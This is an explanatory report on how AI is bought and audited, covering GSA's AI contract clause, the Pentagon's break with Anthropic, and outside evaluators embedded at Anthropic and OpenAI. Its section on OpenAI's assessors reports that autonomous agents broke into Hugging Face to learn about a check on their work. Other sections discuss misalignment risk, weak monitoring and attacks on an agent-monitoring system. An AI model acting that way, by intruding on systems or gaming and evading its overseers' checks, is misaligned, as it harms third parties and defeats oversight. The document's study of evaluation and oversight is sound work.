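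The second draft still applied to companies far down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that it would bind model developers who had never signed a contract with the government. It would do this through flow-downs, clauses that require a contractor to impose the customer's terms on its own suppliers. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir, which sells data software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

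GSA announced the final version on 28 September. It is a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its own purchasing regulations at once and hold the formal rulemaking later. Contracting officers, the officials in charge of individual contracts, can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts. The clause is too new for anyone to know how well suppliers comply.

### How the final clause works

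According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents, AI-enabled document tools and similar products if a language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out. The clause generally doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business.

Suppose a reseller with 200 employees sells a federal agency a tool for summarising documents, under an order worth $2 million. The tool runs Grok on Amazon's Bedrock. The reseller would have five main duties:

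1. It must use its best efforts to check AWS before choosing it and to oversee it afterwards.
2. It must pass the clause on to AWS, because AWS runs the model and handles the agency's documents.
3. It must be able to prove that it complied, using the contract terms it passed on, an attestation (a signed statement of compliance) from AWS and records of its own checks.
4. If it materially violates the clause, for example by letting someone train a model on the agency's documents without permission, it must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours.
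5. If compliance depends on how the agency sets up the tool, it must supply the necessary guidance, documentation and technical means.

The GSA clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. If OpenAI sold to an agency under the clause, for example, the agency could test the model's safety even if OpenAI's terms banned bypassing safety measures, as in its May 2025 contract.

But the clause can override a supplier's policy only where the two conflict. GSA removed the ban on refusals, so a developer's rule against helping to design weapons does not obviously conflict with the clause.

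### The reseller and the developer

Small contractors complained mainly that the March draft would make them answer for companies far more powerful than themselves. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* called it impractical to make the main contractor verify and police its AI suppliers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, repeated the complaint in August about the second draft. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) said that most contractors don't run the model and can't answer for it.

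Our reseller, for example, would have had to promise something that only xAI could deliver, and xAI would have little reason to open its test records to a company with 200 employees.

GSA partly addressed the objection. Under the June draft, the contractor would have had to exercise due diligence over the model's developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Under the final text, it has to vet only subcontractors, and only companies that handle government data count as subcontractors. "Best efforts" may be a demanding standard, but a reseller that fails to get evidence can at least show that it asked for it.

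GSA also capped what a contractor owes towards decommissioning the AI if an agency ends an order because the contractor broke the rules. The cap is 25% of the order's value, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000. If our reseller earns a 5% margin, it would expect a profit of $100,000 on that order, so it could still owe five times that. It also remains responsible for carrying out the whole clause.

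The narrower definition of a subcontractor makes the reseller's job easier but appears to exempt xAI from the clause. AWS keeps developers out of the accounts that run their models, so xAI never handles the agency's documents and the reseller doesn't have to pass the clause on to xAI. AWS would sign the attestation, although it can't retrain Grok.

If the reseller bought Grok directly from xAI, xAI's servers would process the agency's documents and xAI would have to accept the agency's safety terms. Buying Grok indirectly keeps the agency's data away from xAI, but it also means xAI doesn't have to accept those terms.

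Nvidia had argued for roughly this result. Bruce Andrews, its head of external affairs, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This rule makes sense for data security, because a company that never receives the data can't leak it, but it works badly for output safety, because a model's faults come largely from the company that trained it. Nvidia also publishes open models, so it had an interest in keeping developers of such models out of the clause.

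Open-weight models raised the same problem. A contractor can download such a model without dealing with its developer, so it has no contract in which to put the government's terms. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, complained that the June draft's flow-downs (terms that contractors must pass on to their suppliers) were unworkable for these models' developers, and called for changes (PSC 2026). The final clause waives the requirement to pass on the rules about foreign control for models released with their code and training data as well as their weights, but not for models released as weights alone.

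Where the flow-down applies, it may give small contractors some of the bargaining power they lack. xAI can refuse a request from one reseller and lose almost nothing. But if every contractor that buys directly from xAI for a federal agency needs xAI to sign the same terms, xAI must sign or give up those sales. EU data protection law already helps OpenAI's small customers in a similar way.

### What an agency can ask about the model

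The most useful new right is to be told about changes that make a model less safe. The contractor must notify the agency within seven calendar days if a material change materially increases bias, weakens the model's safeguards, or makes its answers worse or less truthful. In its May 2025 contract, OpenAI promised notice only when an update reduced functionality.

Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. Our reseller might not notice for months that a new version of Grok had weaker safeguards, and xAI would have no duty under the clause to tell it. In *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026), lawyers at Parker Poe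 advised contractors to ask developers for this information, but the developers may refuse.

Agencies can also run their own automated tests, with the contractor's help, on the version of the product their staff use. They can test for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else they choose. Testing that version matters because the reseller's filters and instructions might make it much safer, or less safe, than Grok on its own.

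An agency that dislikes what it finds may suspend the model at any time, a right that OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts don't give customers. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed the model's performance problems. The final wording is broader, but it no longer ties the suspension to fixing those problems.

| Duty in the final clause | What it mainly protects | What the developer might have to do |
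|---|---|---|
| Limit the use of government data and delete it at the end | Data security | Keep the data out of training |
| Report material violations within 72 hours | Whatever the violation harmed, often data | Report its own violations, if the clause reaches it |
| Report weakened safeguards within seven days | Output safety, and perhaps severe risk | Explain the change |
| Allow government tests | Output safety | Fix the faults, if it wants to keep the sale |
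| Make reasonable efforts towards accurate, objective answers | Output safety | Train the model differently |
| Offer access to a replacement model before a switch | The agency's own work | Run two versions at once |

In the second draft, GSA changed the clause's title from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding "Data" within language models. Many of the clause's most precise duties concern data. For example, when a contract ends, the contractor must delete even the parameters of a model it fine-tuned for the agency, and document the deletion.

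The duties about the model's behaviour are looser. A contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy, but our reseller can only configure it. None of the duties deals specifically with severe risk. An agency could learn from a report of weakened safeguards, or from its own tests, that a model had become more likely to help with a cyberattack, but it doesn't have to run those tests.

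The last duty in the table protects agencies from disruption. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new models for 30 days if the new one is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. If another company controls when the model is retired, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access. If OpenAI retires a preview on two weeks' notice, the agency might get one week to test the replacement.

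Zava, who writes about running AI in companies, suggests that private buyers copy these terms but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. If enough buyers copied the terms, developers might find it easier to give everyone the same notice.

An agency could also use its testing rights for political purposes. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA cut most of the wording on these principles from the final clause, and Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the cut with "Hallelujah". But agencies may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know what that phrase meant, though she wanted the government to test for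 bias. An official could use such a test to press a developer to remove either a false stereotype or an accurate answer that the administration disliked.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

GSA published its draft AI clause in March, a week after the federal government broke with Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects the two events, and Baker Botts said the draft would make the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic a standard term for every AI vendor.

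The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military used Claude on classified networks. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the freedom to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

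Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also said that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life. Limiting use to "all lawful purposes" would therefore permit much of what worried Anthropic.

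The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. It objected on principle, saying it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions, and officials feared that a supplier might withdraw or restrict a tool during a military operation. The objection has some merit, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. But if the Pentagon really did not want either use, accepting the two limits would have made little practical difference to it.

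The Pentagon set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic did not give way, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and GSA removed it from its main catalogue of standing contracts. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. It said the deal respected similar limits, although it had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard.

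The contract was small for Anthropic, which had reported annualised revenue of about $14 billion. The designation threatened to cost it far more. Hegseth claimed that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, although the formal designation was narrower. The designation put defence contractors in the position of Van Loo's enforcer-firms, except that the government wanted them to shun a supplier that had insisted on a safety limit.

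Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The second suit went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because the Pentagon had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that requires companies to bring their challenges there. That court has since ruled for the Pentagon. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes the result to a broad reading of the act and warns that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

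The ruling therefore supports the Pentagon's power to keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. If developers respond by arguing only in private, outsiders will find it harder to learn which safety limits a government customer has asked developers to remove.

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. If it had given in, the terms of the Pentagon's contract would have changed, but the Claude that other customers use might have stayed the same. The people at risk would have been those the military watched or attacked, who have no say in the contract.

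### How federal agencies bought Grok

Federal buyers were more patient with xAI. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler on X, the Pentagon announced that xAI, OpenAI and Google would each get a contract the same size as Anthropic's. The Pentagon had presumably chosen the four companies before the scandal, but it still went ahead with xAI's contract.

WIRED reported that GSA had been preparing to offer Grok to federal staff and dropped the plan after the outburst, but that the White House then told it to bring Grok back. On 25 September, GSA announced a deal that let any agency use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. Four days later, Microsoft put Grok 4 on general sale with its safety warning.

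xAI charged only 42 cents per agency, so GSA could not have put much financial pressure on it by threatening to leave. But xAI presumably wanted the publicity and future sales, so GSA could have made the deal conditional on better test results. GSA did not announce any such condition.

In January 2026, while Apple was rejecting versions of the Grok app over sexual images of real people, Hegseth announced that Grok would go onto the Pentagon's networks. He said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". xAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard the following month. The Pentagon dropped a supplier over its limits on use and took on one whose model had repeatedly produced abusive content. Neither decision gave developers a commercial reason to make their models more cautious.

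### What city officials report

City governments buy AI with far less money and fewer lawyers. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven American cities. Their study covered AI in general, not just foundation models.

Researchers found that purchasing rules written decades ago largely determined which AI tools a city examined and who had the power to object. Cities usually invite competing bids for expensive purchases, and officials can ask vendors about testing and bias then. But cities acquired many AI tools without bids, because the tools cost too little to require them, were free trials or donations, or came as new features in software the cities already used.

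Some cities had started to ask vendors specific questions about their AI and to add new terms to contracts. Employees said they struggled to get answers from vendors and often lacked the expertise to judge the answers they got. These employees' jobs included overseeing AI, so cities with nobody in that role may well check less.

GSA's clause and the EU's model clauses are both written for an official who has a contract and a chance to change it. An employee who starts a free trial accepts the vendor's terms with a click, perhaps before anyone in the purchasing department knows the city is using the tool.

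## Can customers share the work of auditing developers?

A city employee who starts a free trial will not audit the model behind it, but one outside auditor could inspect the model for all of the thousands of organisations that use it. In the earlier cost example, a specialist review was too expensive for one company but worth buying when ten shared the cost.

Customers rarely organise audits of developers themselves. Suppose a thorough audit costs $6 million a year and the developer has 300,000 business customers. Each customer's share would be only $20, but customers could read the published result without paying, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The developer can avoid this problem by commissioning the audit and adding $20 a year to each customer's bill. Most audits of technology suppliers work roughly this way. The supplier chooses the auditor, agrees what the auditor will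 inspect, pays the fee and shows the result to customers who ask. The drawback is that the auditor relies on the company it is judging for income.

### Four certificates

Business customers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria from the US accountants' professional body. The report must cover security, and the supplier can add privacy, confidentiality and other subjects. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given day, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. To test one control, the auditor might take a sample of employees who left during the year and check that the supplier closed their accounts, but the audit doesn't have to include any tests of the AI model.

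ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. A certification body checks that a company has made someone responsible for AI risks, that it assesses how its systems affect people, and that it reviews and corrects its own work. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company could decide that its chatbot may invent one answer in 50, document its reasons, monitor the rate and still be certified.

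The Cloud Security Alliance has built a scheme called STAR for AI around its long questionnaire for AI suppliers. At the first level, a company answers the questions itself and posts the answers in a public registry. The second level adds outside assurance, including an ISO 42001 certificate.

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing behaviour. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Testers try to make an agent leak data, give harmful answers or make things up, and repeat the tests at least every quarter. The start-up has a reason to want accurate tests, because bad ones would lead to insurance claims, but also a reason to let plenty of customers pass.

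| | What it mainly tests | Who does the testing | What a customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls, mostly over data and systems | An accounting firm | A confidential report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management processes | A certification body | A certificate with a stated scope |
| STAR for AI | Controls and management processes | The supplier, joined by outsiders at the second level | An entry in a public registry |
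| AIUC-1 | Controls and an agent's behaviour | An outside auditor and technical testers | A certificate |

OpenAI and Anthropic have SOC 2 reports, as do Google, Microsoft and AWS for their cloud services. Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, and the three cloud companies hold certificates for some of their AI services. A buyer has to check what each one covers. Amazon's certificate for Bedrock covers how Amazon runs the service, not how Anthropic trained the Claude model that Bedrock hosts. AIUC-1 certifies agents, which are finished products, so a software company could pass by putting good filters around a weak model. ElevenLabs, which makes voice models, has the certification for its agents.

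Software companies buy SOC 2 reports because corporate customers ask for them, and no general law requires them. This shows that customers can bring about a shared audit when they want one, though so far they have done so mainly for data security.

### What a deeper audit would inspect

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much more thorough inspection of the leading developers. An auditor would check whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage while only the developer's own staff are using it.

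The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At level one, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can reach conclusions mainly about one system. At level four, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of January 2026 at level one. They want the most advanced developers to reach level two soon, which would give auditors more access to private information and make them less reliant on what the developer tells them. They say levels three and four are not yet feasible.

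An auditor at these levels might see a model's internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. No developer would give 300,000 customers that much access, and every extra inspector adds a risk that secrets leak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Apart from the cost, the risk of leaks is a good reason to have one trusted auditor instead of many separate inspections.

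Brundage and colleagues argue that downstream businesses would prefer audited models if it were clearer who bears the risk of failure. A bank choosing between two similar models should pick the audited one if it knows it would have to pay for mistakes. But they doubt that market demand will be enough. They want governments to require audits in their own purchasing and to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks.

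The doubt looks justified, because the standard contracts already make it fairly clear that customers bear most losses apart from copyright claims, yet customers have not organised audits of this kind. Clarifying who is responsible also would not make a customer pay for harm to strangers. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work or influence if developers adopted the proposal.

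### METR at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show what an outsider can add. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR judged the risk to be low because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

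For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, beginning in February, to assess the risks from AI agents that work inside those companies. In its June progress report, METR (2026) told supporters that such an assessment could be repeated periodically, which it considered much more promising than assessing one model at its release. Customers choosing between developers would also find it easier to compare results from the same assessor over the same month.

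The next review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

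Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a bank that had read the public report carefully would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and a questionnaire was unlikely to correct it.

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced much deeper access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks at Anthropic and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may comment publicly on those redactions. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But unlike those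 examiners, whom a bank can't ask to leave, METR has no legal right to be there.

METR published the results of a high-access assessment on 5 November. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

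Customers and other outsiders can read METR's conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but they have to trust METR on much of the reasoning because they cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, which appears broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

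### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme followed an incident in the summer of 2026, when its autonomous agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an investigation by two METR staff and a contractor, who spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact their account, but the investigators said it had cut nothing important.

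Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This seriously limits what a customer can do alone, since a customer's trial starts with the finished product.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November.

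| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and its monitoring | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, no payment |
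| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish results about such models. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and report publicly which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

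Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks talking to employees matters because they tell investigators what they have missed. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can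 ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He says Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

These terms are too new to have produced much evidence. Transluce, for example, can't finish its six weeks before mid-January 2027. But METR's earlier work found faults that a developer can fix. METR reported in October that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and had found several new weaknesses. A similar test at Anthropic in March also found new weaknesses.

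### Did customers ask for any of this?

Nothing in these announcements suggests that customers demanded the assessments. Anthropic cites its wish to be publicly accountable, and an agreement with the White House in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI made its promise after the attack on Hugging Face and a similar commitment by Anthropic. A year earlier, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it used outside testing to confirm safety claims, find blind spots and increase transparency.

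Customers don't appear to have paid either. METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. With that money, it doesn't have to please developers to pay its staff, but donors are funding a service that businesses could have bought.

Anthropic lists one downstream business, the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator, and says it is in early discussions with another, Hugging Face. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to its own clients. Those clients would want a candid assessment, but some of Accenture's revenue depends on Claude selling well. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate. A firm can meet that condition and still lose money if it publishes a damning report.

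Any customer can read METR's conclusions for free, but no major buyer appears to have said publicly that it chose or rejected a model because of them. This may be because METR has been studying whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work or speed up AI research dangerously. An online shop has little reason to pay for those studies, since it wants to know how often Claude invents a refund policy. The certificates that customers request mostly concern data security, while donors and political pressure have produced the assessments of severe risk.

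### Who pays the auditor

Good evidence that payment affects an auditor's honesty comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain industrial plants had to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

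1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone.

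The result is encouraging because the people who benefited were neighbours breathing the air, not the plants' customers. Severe risks from AI also threaten people who aren't customers. But the regulator in Gujarat could punish a plant for exceeding a numerical limit, and the technicians could check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. Auditors of AI have no agreed limit for deception or sabotage, and two competent teams can interpret the same transcripts differently.

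An assessor that works for nothing can also have a conflict of interest. METR would not lose a fee by criticising Anthropic harshly, but it could lose its access, and with it much of its influence. A central pool of money would not remove that pressure unless someone other than the developer also chose the assessor and decided what it may see. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies, and rules to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

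Factory inspections for global brands are a closer parallel to customers auditing AI developers. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 inspections in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid instead of the brand, when a member of the team had inspected the factory before, and when the team had less training. The researchers did not assign payment at random, so the factories that paid for their own inspections may have differed in other ways. The finding about repeat visits is a problem for AI audits, because an assessor needs months inside a developer to understand its systems and may become friends with its staff in that time.

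A certificate can also give false comfort. In 2012 a garment factory in Karachi received a respected certificate for working conditions a few weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 people.

AI customers have not agreed to share audits the way clothing brands did after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. More than 200 brands eventually signed a binding agreement with trade unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. The brands paid for shared inspections according to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. The inspectors published their reports on more than 1,600 factories, and brands had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make repairs. By the Accord's own count, factories fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections.

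The brands had advantages that AI customers lack. The factories depended on their orders, an engineer could see a cracked column, and a disaster had shamed the brands into acting together. An online shop has no comparable leverage over Anthropic. The large cloud providers and the biggest corporate customers might have it if they jointly paid for an auditor and agreed to stop selling or using a model whose developer refused to fix a serious fault. Because the large cloud providers own stakes in some of those developers, they would have to let someone else choose the auditor.
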